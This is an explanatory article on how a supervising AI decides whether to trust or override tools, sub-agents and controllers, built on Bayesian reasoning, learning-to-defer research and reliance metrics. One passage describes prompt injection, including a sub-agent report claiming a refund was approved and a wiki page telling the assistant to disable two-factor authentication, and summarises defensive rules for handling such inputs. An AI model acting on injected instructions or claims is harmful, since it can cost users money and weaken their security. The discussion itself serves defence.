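# When a supervising AI should defer to the specialized subsystems beneath it

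## What a supervising AI is and how it can misplace trust

Many AI systems work in layers. A general model, usually a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write language), plans the work and produces the final answer. It calls on narrower components, such as a calculator, a search engine, a network trained to predict one quantity, a second language model with its own sub-task, or a robot's motion controller. The general model is the *supervisor*, and any component beneath it is a *specialist*. The supervisor has to decide whether to accept each specialist's output. It can accept a wrong output or reject a right one, as two invented cases show.

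A company's purchasing assistant, a language model, has to total an order of 48 boxes at 19 dollars each. It calls a calculator program that a faulty software update has broken, and the program returns 9,120. The model would have correctly answered 912 on its own, but it copies the calculator's figure into the order, and the company pays ten times what it should. This is a *harmful acceptance*, in which the supervisor would have been right alone, but the specialist is wrong and so is the final answer.

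Another language model monitors a pumping station. A small predictor beneath it, trained on vibration recordings, raises an alarm about a bearing in one of the pumps. Flow and temperature look normal, and from those readings alone the supervisor would have judged the pump healthy. It keeps to that judgment, dismisses the alarm as noise and leaves the pump running. The bearing seizes overnight. This is a *missed correction*, in which the supervisor is wrong on its own, the specialist is right, and the final answer is still wrong.

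*Deference* means the supervisor gives the specialist's output as its own answer or lets the specialist's action proceed. An *override* means the supervisor rejects the output or interrupts the action. A blanket instruction to favor one prevents some failures but makes the opposite kind more common. If the station's owners had told the supervisor to obey every alarm, the bearing would have survived, but the pumps would also have stopped for every false alarm. The aim is *calibrated deference*, which means following the specialist when it is more likely to be right and overriding it when it is not.

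### Four arrangements

The evidence on deference comes from four kinds of system, and they differ in what the supervisor gets to see.

The simplest case is a model calling a tool. OpenAI (2025) describes the mechanics in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. The model starts with a list of tools and notes on what each one does and how to phrase a request. To use one, it writes a message addressed to that tool. The program runs, its response is added to the conversation as a new message labeled "tool", and the model continues. So the supervisor receives the specialist's output as more text in the conversation. In that form, a calculator's result and a trained predictor's diagnosis look much alike, even if the calculator is almost never wrong and the predictor is wrong one time in five.

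An agent, a language model that takes actions over many steps, can also hand parts of a job to other agents, its sub-agents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 400 test tasks for this arrangement, calls the supervisor an orchestrator. The orchestrator creates sub-agents and chooses each one's role, underlying model, tools and local context, meaning the instructions and background it can read. Each sub-agent works alone and reports back. In these tests the orchestrator could not use tools or answer the tasks itself, and the researchers hid part of the task's context from it, so it could not check a report by redoing the work. This is an extreme version of a common position. Delegation saves effort because the supervisor does not repeat the sub-agent's work, but that also means the supervisor often knows less about the sub-task than the sub-agent does.

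In the merging arrangement, several models answer the same question independently, and another model reads their answers and writes a final one. An orchestrator's sub-agents usually each handle a different part of a job, but here every model answers the whole question, so the supervisor can see where they disagree. Their agreement is harder to interpret, because models trained on much the same text can share a mistake, and five matching answers may then be little better evidence than one.

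The last arrangement puts a planner above a robot's learned controller, which learned its movements from demonstrations or practice rather than hand-written rules. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the usual division of labor, in which models select actions, controllers combine those actions with sensor feedback to compute commands, and motors carry out the commands. Slow planning can run alongside fast correction at the point of contact, as long as the two stay consistent. In the survey's running example, a robot has to find and wash a cup, but its gripper closes without securing it. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may not have suited the cup, or the motion may have come too late, and the planner can't tell which from the miss alone. It has to decide on evidence like this whether to let the controller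 try again. It also has to decide quickly, because the arm and its surroundings keep changing while it computes, and a bad movement can continue during the delay.

### Consulting, believing and letting act

People use "trust" for at least three decisions a supervisor makes about a specialist: whether to consult it, whether to believe its output, and whether to let it act.

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure in consulting called tool overuse, in which a model calls a tool for a question it could have answered correctly without one. The tool overuse rate is α × β, where α is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. A model that can answer 80 percent of a test correctly without tools, but calls a tool on half of those questions, has a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

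This rate counts calls and doesn't measure what the model did with the results. A model that uses a calculator to compute 7 × 8 and reports 56 has wasted a little time but has not misplaced any trust. Qian and colleagues also found that, with the small models they tested, using a tool sometimes led to a wrong answer on a question the model could have solved without it. But a model's overuse rate doesn't determine how often it accepts bad results, since even a model that rarely overuses tools can accept every bad result it receives.

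Saying that a language model believes an output is shorthand for saying that it lets the output settle its answer. The purchasing assistant was justified in calling a calculator, and the pumping station was right to have a vibration monitor. Both invented failures came afterward, in deciding whether to believe the figure or the alarm.

Believing a specialist and letting it act are separate decisions. Suppose a sub-agent reports that a database table is corrupt and proposes to delete it. The supervisor may accept the diagnosis but block the deletion, since looking for a backup takes a minute and the deletion is permanent. Conversely, a planner may doubt that the controller has found the best grip on a towel but let it try, because picking up a dropped towel takes a few seconds. Whether to let a specialist act depends on how likely it is to be right, what happens if it is wrong, and whether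 anyone can undo the result.

A supervisor that does nothing ignores a tool but defers to a controller. The tool's result stays in the conversation until the supervisor uses it, while the controller's movement continues until something stops it.

The question of when to defer is about when a supervising AI should believe a subsystem and when it should let one act. When to consult a subsystem is a separate question with its own research literature, and it concerns the resources consulting takes and whether the supervisor knows its own limits.

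Engineers and psychologists encountered the same problem decades ago with human supervisors, such as pilots using autopilots and plant operators monitoring alarm panels. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used *misuse* for relying on automation too heavily and *disuse* for neglecting it, whether by never turning it on or by ignoring or switching off an alarm that has given too many false warnings. The purchasing assistant's error is misuse, and the pumping station's is disuse. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust should match what the automation can do, which they called calibration. They used a separate term, resolution, for how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a specialist is right 90 times in 100, and a supervisor accepts 90 of those 100 outputs without regard to which are right, the supervisor's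 overall level of trust matches the specialist's accuracy. But on average it accepts 9 of the 10 wrong outputs and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones.

### Why an output can be evidence without being an order

A specialist's reliability is different from its authority. Its reliability depends on how often its outputs are true, and its authority depends on whether the people in charge have given it the right to direct the work. A sensible person takes a thermometer's reading into account even though the thermometer has no authority. An employer has authority over an accountant but may still be wrong about the tax code.

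Facts and commands are easy to confuse in a language model because both reach it as text. Attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*, placing instructions in a web page or other outside content so that a model reading it will do something its user never asked for. A rule that a model should not take orders from its inputs is a necessary defense, but it is not enough. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attacks that work best in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than crude commands. For example, a sub-agent's report that "the customer has already approved the refund" contains no command, but a supervisor that disobeys every order in its inputs could still pay the refund because it believed the claim.

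Two leading developers have published rules on this point. OpenAI's rules rank the sources of instructions in what the company calls the chain of command. The October 2025 Model Spec puts its own fixed rules first, followed by the company's system messages, developers, users, and default guidelines that context can set aside. Tool messages come last, under the label "No Authority", together with quoted text and the model's own earlier messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the chain as a way to decide which instructions apply in a given situation. The calculator's 9,120 is not an instruction, so a supervisor that gives the calculator no authority still has to decide whether its number is right.

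Tool outputs can gain authority by delegation, and the user need not spell it out. When someone asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to act on the instruction files that come with the code, since the user presumably wants that. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attach two conditions: the implied authority must fit what the user intends, and it must not lead to unintended side effects. For instructions inside tool outputs, the October 2025 text sorts the cases roughly by relevance and risk:

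- If the instruction clearly has nothing to do with the task, the model ignores it.
- If the user clearly intended it and the risk is low, the model follows it.
- If the user may have intended it but it could have serious side effects, the model asks.
- Otherwise the model goes by its best guess and flags the assumption prominently in its answer.

Trust should also depend on where the text comes from. An instruction file in the project's working directory deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. The supervisor must still use judgment when a user explicitly tells it to follow a source. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, and the page includes directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights. The assistant should stop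 and ask. A model that delegates to sub-agents must keep them within the limits the user agreed to for the model itself, and make sure they respect later changes, including a request to stop work.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026, then reorganized it around five values on 29 October 2026, introducing the new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is faithfulness to human intent, and the section on it includes an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. That judgment covers the whole document, so it is only indirect evidence that the October 2025 approach to tool outputs carried over.

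Anthropic's rules are part of the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models and is also used to train them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions inside them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly but should take into account that the email contains them.

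The same scheme covers sub-agents. When one instance of Claude directs others, it has the role a business or user would have, so they should give weight to its instructions. Their reports back to it are conversational input and don't carry that authority. If a sub-agent ends its report with "now delete the old files", the directing instance should treat that as a suggestion.

Askell and colleagues give some guidance on belief as well as authority. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be skeptical of unreliable websites. For the purchasing assistant, this default favors the calculator unless a total ten times the model's own estimate is clear evidence of a fault. It surely is, because 48 × 19 has to be less than 50 × 20, which is 1,000. The vibration predictor is harder to classify because it is neither a well-established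 programming tool nor an unreliable website, so the supervisor has to use the "good judgment" that the constitution calls for in general. Normal flow and temperature readings do not show that the predictor's alarm is false, since a bearing can begin to fail before either one changes. The supervisor would do better to find out how often the predictor's past alarms were right.

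## When following a specialist is the right decision

A supervisor can be right more often if it chooses which source to follow for each type of problem, instead of using the simplest rule, which is to always follow the source with the higher overall accuracy. Suppose a maintenance assistant handles equal numbers of mechanical and electrical faults. Its diagnostic specialist is right on 95 percent of the mechanical faults and 65 percent of the electrical ones, an average of 80 percent. The supervisor alone is right on 55 percent and 85 percent, an average of 70. Always following the specialist gives 80 percent accuracy, while following it on mechanical faults and keeping the supervisor's own diagnosis on electrical ones gives 90.

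In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) divide a task into regions, such as school subjects, and estimate each agent's accuracy in each one. Leaving prices aside, choosing the best agent for each region beats always using the same agent, unless one agent is best in every region, in which case always using it loses nothing.

Two sources that are equally accurate in a region can still be right on different cases within it. Once a supervisor has the specialist's answer, it can also assess how plausible that answer is.

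### The Bayesian rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, makes use of the answer itself. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use it to define a "rational receiver", an ideal against which they compare real language models. The rule needs three quantities:

- q(y), the prior, is the probability the supervisor gives to each possible answer y before it sees the specialist's output.
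- r, the reliability, is the probability that the specialist's answer is right.
- ν(v | y) describes the specialist's mistakes. Among its errors on cases where the true answer is y, it is the share in which the specialist returns the wrong answer v.

Suppose the specialist returns v. If v is true, this happens with probability r. If some other answer y is true, the specialist must have made an error, and this error in particular, which has probability (1 − r) × ν(v | y). To update, the supervisor multiplies the prior of each answer by the matching probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The odds of v against a rival answer y then become

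new odds = old odds × r / [(1 − r) × ν(v | y)]

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the specialist's answer shifts the log-odds by

log(r / (1 − r)) − log ν(v | y)

The first term depends only on how often the specialist is right. The other depends on how unusual this mistake would be: the rarer the error, the stronger the evidence that v is not an error at all. If there are k possible answers and the specialist's errors spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones, ν is 1/(k − 1) and the shift is

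log(r / (1 − r)) + log(k − 1)

A specialist's answer is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, because a specialist that errs at random would seldom land on any particular one. A rational receiver counts its first opinion exactly once, in the odds it held before hearing the specialist, but real language models generally do not.

Suppose a question has four possible answers. The supervisor gives A a probability of 0.70 and B, C and D 0.10 each. A specialist with r = 0.8 returns B. The table shows two scenarios. In the first, the specialist's errors are spread evenly. In the second, 90 percent of its errors when A is true are B, and its other errors are spread evenly.

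| Answer | Prior | Chance of output B, even errors | Updated | Chance of output B, errors lean to B | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.067 | 0.33 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.03 |

If the specialist's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the supervisor should switch to B, which has a probability of about 0.57 of being correct, compared with 0.33 for A. If the specialist habitually mistakes A for B, the supervisor should keep A, which then has a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.36 for B, even though the specialist is right 80 percent of the time in both cases. The supervisor should keep A whenever B makes up more than four-sevenths, or about 57 percent, of the specialist's errors on A.

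When the specialist's errors and the supervisor's remaining probability are both spread evenly, the factor k − 1 appears on both sides and cancels. The supervisor should then follow the specialist exactly when r is higher than the supervisor's confidence in its own favorite answer. Here it should follow the specialist, because r is 0.8 and its own confidence is 0.7. This rule amounts to following the more accurate source in each case, and it stops being correct once either side's errors form a pattern.

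A supervisor that knows the pattern of the specialist's mistakes can use it to improve accuracy. Suppose the priors in the table match how often each answer is true. Always following the specialist then gives 80 percent accuracy. A supervisor that follows it on A, C and D, but answers A when the specialist returns B, is right about 85 percent of the time. This requires a record of the specialist's typical mistakes as well as its average accuracy. For a question with four answers, that record is a small table of true answers against returned ones. For a sub-agent that writes free-form reports, nobody can list all the possible wrong answers, so any estimate of ν will be rough at best.

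### When supervisor and specialist make the same mistakes

Kawada and Kellis distinguish two ways a specialist's errors can be correlated with the supervisor's. The specialist may give the same wrong answers the supervisor already favors, or it may tend to fail on the same cases.

Agreement between a specialist and its supervisor is weaker evidence when their errors tend to coincide. Suppose the specialist in the example returns A, the answer the supervisor already favors. If the specialist's errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers, the probability of A rises from 0.70 to about 0.97. But if 90 percent of its errors consist of returning A, whichever other answer is true, the probability rises only to about 0.91. The chance that both are wrong is then about 9 percent, but a supervisor that assumes even errors will put it at about 3 percent. Kawada and Kellis also prove a more general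 result about receivers that adopt a wrong answer more readily the more they already favored it. Given two sources with equal error rates, such a receiver adopts more wrong answers from the source whose errors match its own.

A specialist can help less when it fails on the same cases as its supervisor. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a numerical example that fits a supervisor and its specialist. The supervisor alone is wrong on 20 percent of cases. The specialist is wrong on 10 percent of the cases the supervisor gets right and 60 percent of those it gets wrong, so its overall error rate is also 20 percent (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 percent of cases, and a supervisor that always picked the right source could reach 96 percent accuracy. Because their errors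 are correlated, both are wrong on 12 percent, so even perfect choices would give only 88 percent accuracy.

A supervisor should also check that a second specialist is independent of the first before counting its agreement as further evidence. In the example with four possible answers and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, one report of B changes the odds of B against A from 1:7 to 12:7. A second report of B, from an independent specialist with the same reliability, would raise them to 144:7. If the second specialist is a copy of the first, its report adds nothing and the odds stay at 12:7.

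Calibrated confidence scores are not enough to solve this problem. A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that statements it gives an 80 percent chance turn out true 80 percent of the time. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, on yes-or-no questions, any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities will in some situations do worse than the least accurate source, unless the rule essentially always follows the same source.

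The rule "follow whichever source is more confident" can do worse than either source alone. Suppose that in a batch of ten cases, source 1 gives each an 80 percent chance of yes, and eight are yes. Source 2 is certain that seven of those eight are yes. It gives each of the remaining three cases a one-in-three chance of yes, and one of them is yes. Both sources are calibrated, but source 1 gets eight right and source 2 gets nine. In another batch of ten they swap roles, so each gets 17 of 20 right overall. In each batch, they disagree on three cases, where one source is 80 percent confident in yes and the other is 67 percent confident in no. The rule selects yes for all three and is right once, so it gets 16 of 20 right overall.

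The rule lacks data on how the sources behave together. In these two batches, when one source gave 80 percent and the other gave one in three, the answer was no in four cases out of six. A supervisor with that record would answer no in such cases and get 18 of the 20 right. Independent errors would also help, but two language models trained on much the same text are unlikely to have them. The theorem's one exception is that a supervisor can safely follow one source by default and override it when another calibrated source is completely certain. The purchasing assistant could have overridden the calculator on this basis.

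The right policy also depends on the supervisor's own competence. A rational receiver with a correct picture of its source can't expect to lose accuracy by seeing an extra answer, a result that Kawada and Kellis take from the statistician I. J. Good (1967). A supervisor that sometimes accepts wrong answers can. Let G be its accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after it receives a right answer, and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. If right answers help it more than wrong ones do, consulting the specialist raises its accuracy exactly when

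r > (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

A weak supervisor with G = 0.30, P⁺ = 0.90 and P⁻ = 0.20 has a threshold of 0.14, so a specialist with r = 0.8 raises its accuracy to 76 percent. A strong supervisor with G = 0.90, P⁺ = 0.98 and P⁻ = 0.50 has a threshold of 0.83, and the same specialist lowers its accuracy slightly, to 88 percent. If a supervisor is strong on some cases and weak on others, a developer therefore can't rely on a fixed instruction such as "always consult the predictor".

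### What mistakes and checks cost

The most probable answer is not always the one to act on. Suppose that at the pumping station, normal flow and temperature leave a 2 percent chance that a bearing is failing. The predictor raises an alarm for 90 percent of failing bearings and 5 percent of healthy ones. After an alarm, the chance of a failing bearing is

0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

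The alarm is still probably false. But if an inspection costs 500 dollars and prevents a seizure that would cost 20,000, ignoring the alarm carries an expected loss of more than 5,000 dollars. The supervisor should order the inspection, and would be right to do so at any chance above 2.5 percent. (A planner that may interrupt a robot's controller weighs losses in a similar way, with much less time to do it.)

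An inspection is one kind of check. A supervisor can also rerun a calculation, ask another model to review a report, or call a person. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain of steps in which each may inherit an error from the one before. A more thorough check is worth paying for if

extra price ≤ loss × chance of an inherited error × added catch rate × (1 − g)

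The added catch rate is the additional share of inherited errors that the better check finds. The last factor accounts for the chance g that the next step makes a new mistake, which would spoil the result regardless of what the check caught.

Real checks sometimes reject correct outputs, which the formula assumes never happens. Suppose 5 percent of a sub-agent's reports are wrong, and each wrong report costs 200 dollars if the supervisor accepts it. Having another model review a report costs 2 dollars. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong reports but also rejects 3 percent of the right ones, each of which costs 50 dollars in repeated work. Per report, the review saves 0.05 × 0.80 × 200 = 8 dollars and adds 0.95 × 0.03 × 50 = 1.43 dollars in repeated work. After subtracting the 2-dollar fee, the net gain is about 4.57 dollars.

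If the sub-agent improves until only 1 percent of its reports are wrong, the same review saves 1.60 dollars, wastes 1.49 and still costs 2, a net loss of about 1.89. Nearly four out of five of the reports that the review rejects are then correct. The review pays for itself only if more than about 2.2 percent of reports are wrong, so a check that was once worthwhile may do harm as the specialist improves.

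*HALLMARK* (2026) found this pattern in the practical task of detecting false citations with language models. The models cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools, and their false alarms far outnumbered their true detections when bad citations were rare. They were worth using only where bad citations were common or where people reviewed the flags afterward.

A check can also share the fault it should detect. If the purchasing assistant tests the calculator's 9,120 by running the same broken calculator again, it gets 9,120 again. Anand and Singh include such a check in their model, alongside an independent one that costs more. Suppose a test that relies on the specialist's own tool costs 1 dollar and catches 80 percent of errors if the tool works, but 10 percent if it is faulty. An independent reviewer costs 5 dollars and catches 70 percent in either case. With a 5 percent error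 rate and a loss of 200 dollars per missed error, the cheaper test is the better choice unless the chance that the tool is faulty exceeds about 71 percent. A reviewer who cost more than 7 dollars would never be worth hiring. Anand and Singh tested their results only in simulations of their own model, so they clarify the decision but don't estimate how often real checks fail.

A supervisor does not need to check every output. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider a system with a cheap confidence score for each output and a reliable but expensive check. If the score is calibrated, the best policy is to accept outputs above one threshold, reject those below a lower one, and pay for the check in between. The thresholds depend on the expected cost of each choice. Suppose accepting a wrong output loses 200 dollars and rejecting a right one loses 50.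 For an output with score w, accepting costs (1 − w) × 200 dollars on average and rejecting costs w × 50. If the expensive check never errs and costs 2 dollars, the supervisor should accept above 0.99, reject below 0.04 and check everything else. If the check costs 30 dollars, the supervisor should use it only between 0.60 and 0.85, and if it costs more than 40, the supervisor should never use it.

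Even a calibrated cheap score saves money only if it is often close to 0 or 1. Kiyani and colleagues call this property sharpness, and it resembles what Lee and See call resolution.

### Learning to defer

A developer can train a separate program to choose between the sources, so the supervisor doesn't have to estimate all these quantities. Researchers call this *learning to defer*. In its original setting, a model either answers a case or passes it to an outside decision-maker, often a human expert. Here, the supervisor is the model and the specialist is the outside decision-maker.

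An older method, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer at a fixed penalty, so it declines whenever it is unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the decision-maker's actual loss on each case. The quantity to minimize is the total, over all training cases, of

(1 − s) × loss of the model's answer + s × loss of the decision-maker's answer

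where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it answers. If the decision-maker were equally good at everything, the two methods would coincide. The authors give the example of a model that is bad at detecting a melanoma without pigment, when the doctor who would receive the case is even worse at it. Under rejection learning the model passes these cases on because it is unsure. Under learning to defer it answers them.

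Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad, the best possible rule is to pass a case to the expert if the expert's chance of being right on it is at least as high as the probability of the model's own best answer. This is the comparison of 0.8 with 0.7 from the four-answer example, except that the chance of being right now varies with the case. To discourage unnecessary consultation, developers can add a penalty to the expert's expected loss, as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does with a fixed amount per consultation.

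Each training example needs the input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The loss above is hard to minimize directly, so Mozannar and Sontag minimize a smoother substitute. They give the model one extra output, "defer", next to its ordinary answers. On each example, training rewards the model for putting probability on the correct answer and, if the expert was right, on "defer" as well. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible rule. Training the answers and the choice together also helps a small model, because it can concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak.

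Montreuil and colleagues extended the method to systems that choose among several experts and also decide what additional information, such as a retrieved document, to give the chosen one. An expert that is worse without help can then become the best choice if the information improves its answer enough to justify obtaining it. The training examples must still include the correct answers and each expert's unaided answers, but some of the additional information may be missing.

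A language model that judges outputs by reading them in the conversation needs no labeled examples, so it can start on the first day with a new specialist. It also sees the answer before deciding, whereas the trained router in these methods chooses from the input alone. In the four-answer example with a specialist that mistakes A for B, a router would send every case to the specialist and score 80 percent, 5 points less than a supervisor that distrusts B could score. A router trained before the calculator's faulty update would keep sending it sums, while a model that reads the output can notice that 9,120 is far too large.

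The trained router has the advantage of having learned from correct answers. A language model's willingness to accept a specialist's output may not match the specialist's reliability. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, compared the two approaches for the related decision of when to seek help. They let Gemini 2.5 Flash decide in four tasks, including medical diagnosis and database questions, and then replaced its judgment with a rule that called for help only when the likelihood of improving the answer passed a learned threshold. Under the rule, the model asked for help much less often and missed no more of the cases in which help mattered.

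### Judging a specialist that knows more

A supervisor often consults a specialist because it can't do the task itself. One could therefore object to calibrated deference on the grounds that a supervisor unable to produce the answer is also unable to judge it, so it can only obey or ignore the specialist.

One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the two factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument about long logical deductions, using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A transformer (the usual design for language models) with a fixed number of layers can verify a finished deduction, but producing one is a much harder kind of problem.

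Some checks are quick because they test only part of an answer. The last digit of 48 × 19 must be 2, since 8 × 9 is 72, so a supervisor can reject 9,120 without doing the multiplication. The same test would wrongly pass 922. Kawada and Kellis describe checks of this kind for ten types of problem. Testing whether a physical quantity has the right sign won't catch a wrong value with the right sign, but checking a proposed solution against every clause of a logic puzzle will catch any error.

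However, someone has to supply the check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models' advantage at checking does not carry over to writing the standard to check against, and gaps in that standard affect every later judgment. For factual questions, it is less clear that checking is easier than answering. Earlier research found no such advantage on a set of everyday search questions, but *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes that interpretation and attributes the result to the facts being well covered in training data.

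Experiments give the objection some support. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's solutions to mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally better at checking them too, but strong models' errors were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, whereas weak models often contradict themselves. These models are well behind today's best, so the exact rates will have changed, but a supervisor with a superior specialist faces the kind of errors that Qwen2.5-72B was worst at catching.

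Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, in 39 percent of the cases where checkers wrongly rejected a correct solution, they had made a mistake in their own attempt. This kind of check loses the advantages of checking because it is only a second attempt at the problem, made by the weaker party, and it leads to missed corrections.

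Self-checking is weaker still. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports that a model is less than twice as likely to call its own solution sound when the solution is right as when it is wrong. In the four-answer example, such a verdict for B would raise its odds against A from 1:7 to at most 2:7, still far too low to change the answer. A stronger model could choose usefully among the same solutions.

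A checker that is far too weak can do worse than chance. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model question another's answers and marked some answers as trustworthy based on the exchange. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on extremely difficult questions, the marked answers were right 15 percent of the time and the others 22 percent. The smaller model could object only on subjects it partly recognized, and it accepted what it could not evaluate. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both much stronger, the marked answers were right 28 percentage points more often than the others.

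The other reply to the objection is that a supervisor can rely on a track record without understanding the work. Bhatt and colleagues estimate each agent's accuracy in a region by counting its right and wrong answers and adding a few imaginary ones to represent the starting assumption. Suppose a predictor has been right on 18 of 20 bearings of one type, and the supervisor adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. The estimate is 19/22, or about 86 percent. The supervisor can calculate this without knowing anything about vibration, as long as someone eventually finds out which bearings were failing.

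For many tasks, nobody learns the result, or the supervisor's own decisions hide it. If the supervisor always blocks a sub-agent's proposed repair, it never learns whether the repair would have worked. Kiyani and colleagues face the same problem when deciding whether a model should seek help, because they can see the benefit of help only when the model asks for it. Their algorithm therefore asks for help at random in a small share of the cases where it would otherwise proceed alone.

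A record also shows only how the specialist performed in the past, on the kinds of case that came up then. The purchasing assistant's calculator may have been right on thousands of orders before an update broke it. A supervisor relying on that record alone would have accepted its answer of 9,120.

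## How to measure whether deference is well placed

The easiest measure is the agreement rate, which is how often a supervisor's final answer matches the specialist's. A supervisor that always agrees scores 100 percent, which is ideal if the specialist is always right but harmful if it is usually wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists similar measures from research on people advised by AI. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move an estimate toward the AI's. Like the agreement rate, both measure how much people followed the AI, not whether doing so was wise.

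The specialist's accuracy alone doesn't show whether deference is well placed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider an adviser that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions and a person who follows it on 7 of the 10. If the person rejects the three wrong answers, the final accuracy is 100 percent, because rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the right one. If the person rejects three right answers instead, it is 40 percent.

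If the specialist's accuracy is known, the agreement rate limits how accurate the supervisor can be. Suppose a specialist is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the supervisor follows it on only 75. At most 10 of the 25 rejected answers can be wrong, so the supervisor rejects at least 15 right answers to fix at most 10 wrong ones. In general, a supervisor can be more accurate than a specialist of accuracy *a* only if the fraction of questions on which it follows the specialist is greater than 2*a* − 1, which is 80 percent here.

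Final accuracy is ambiguous too, since it can rise without any improvement in judgment. If advice is usually right, people who follow more of it indiscriminately will be right more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something like this when it added written explanations to AI advice. The share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow advice more, and the increase did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

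### Two rates instead of one

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring the two kinds of success separately. They devised their rates for people advised by AI, and tried them on 200 participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change the answer. The first answer is essential. Without it, nobody can tell whether a person who ends up agreeing with right advice was persuaded by it or had the same idea already. For that reason the rates use only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

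- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person accepts the advice, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer, out of those where that answer was right and the advice was wrong.

When these measures are applied to layered AI systems, the supervisor takes the place of the person and the specialist takes the place of the AI. Missed corrections then lower relative AI reliance, and harmful acceptances lower relative self-reliance.

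Participants who saw no explanations scored 30 percent on the first rate and 72 percent on the second. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 30 percent as severe under-reliance. But they had chosen the reviews so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and the participants alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, so sticking to their own answers did little to reduce their accuracy. The two rates describe how someone handles advice, but judging whether they handle it well also requires knowing how accurate the person and the AI each are.

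### A thousand cases

Suppose an engineer tests a supervisor and a specialist on 1,000 faults. Each first diagnoses every fault alone. The supervisor then sees the specialist's diagnosis and gives a final one.

| Who is right alone | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Only the specialist | 270 | 150 | 120 (missed corrections) |
| Only the supervisor | 90 | 75 | 15 (harmful acceptances) |
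| Neither | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 785 | 215 |

The supervisor alone is right in 650 cases (65 percent) and the specialist alone in 830 (83 percent). Together they are right in 78.5 percent. Relative AI reliance is 150/270, about 56 percent, and relative self-reliance is 75/90, about 83 percent. The *selector oracle*, which always picks a right answer if either source has one, would be right in 92 percent.

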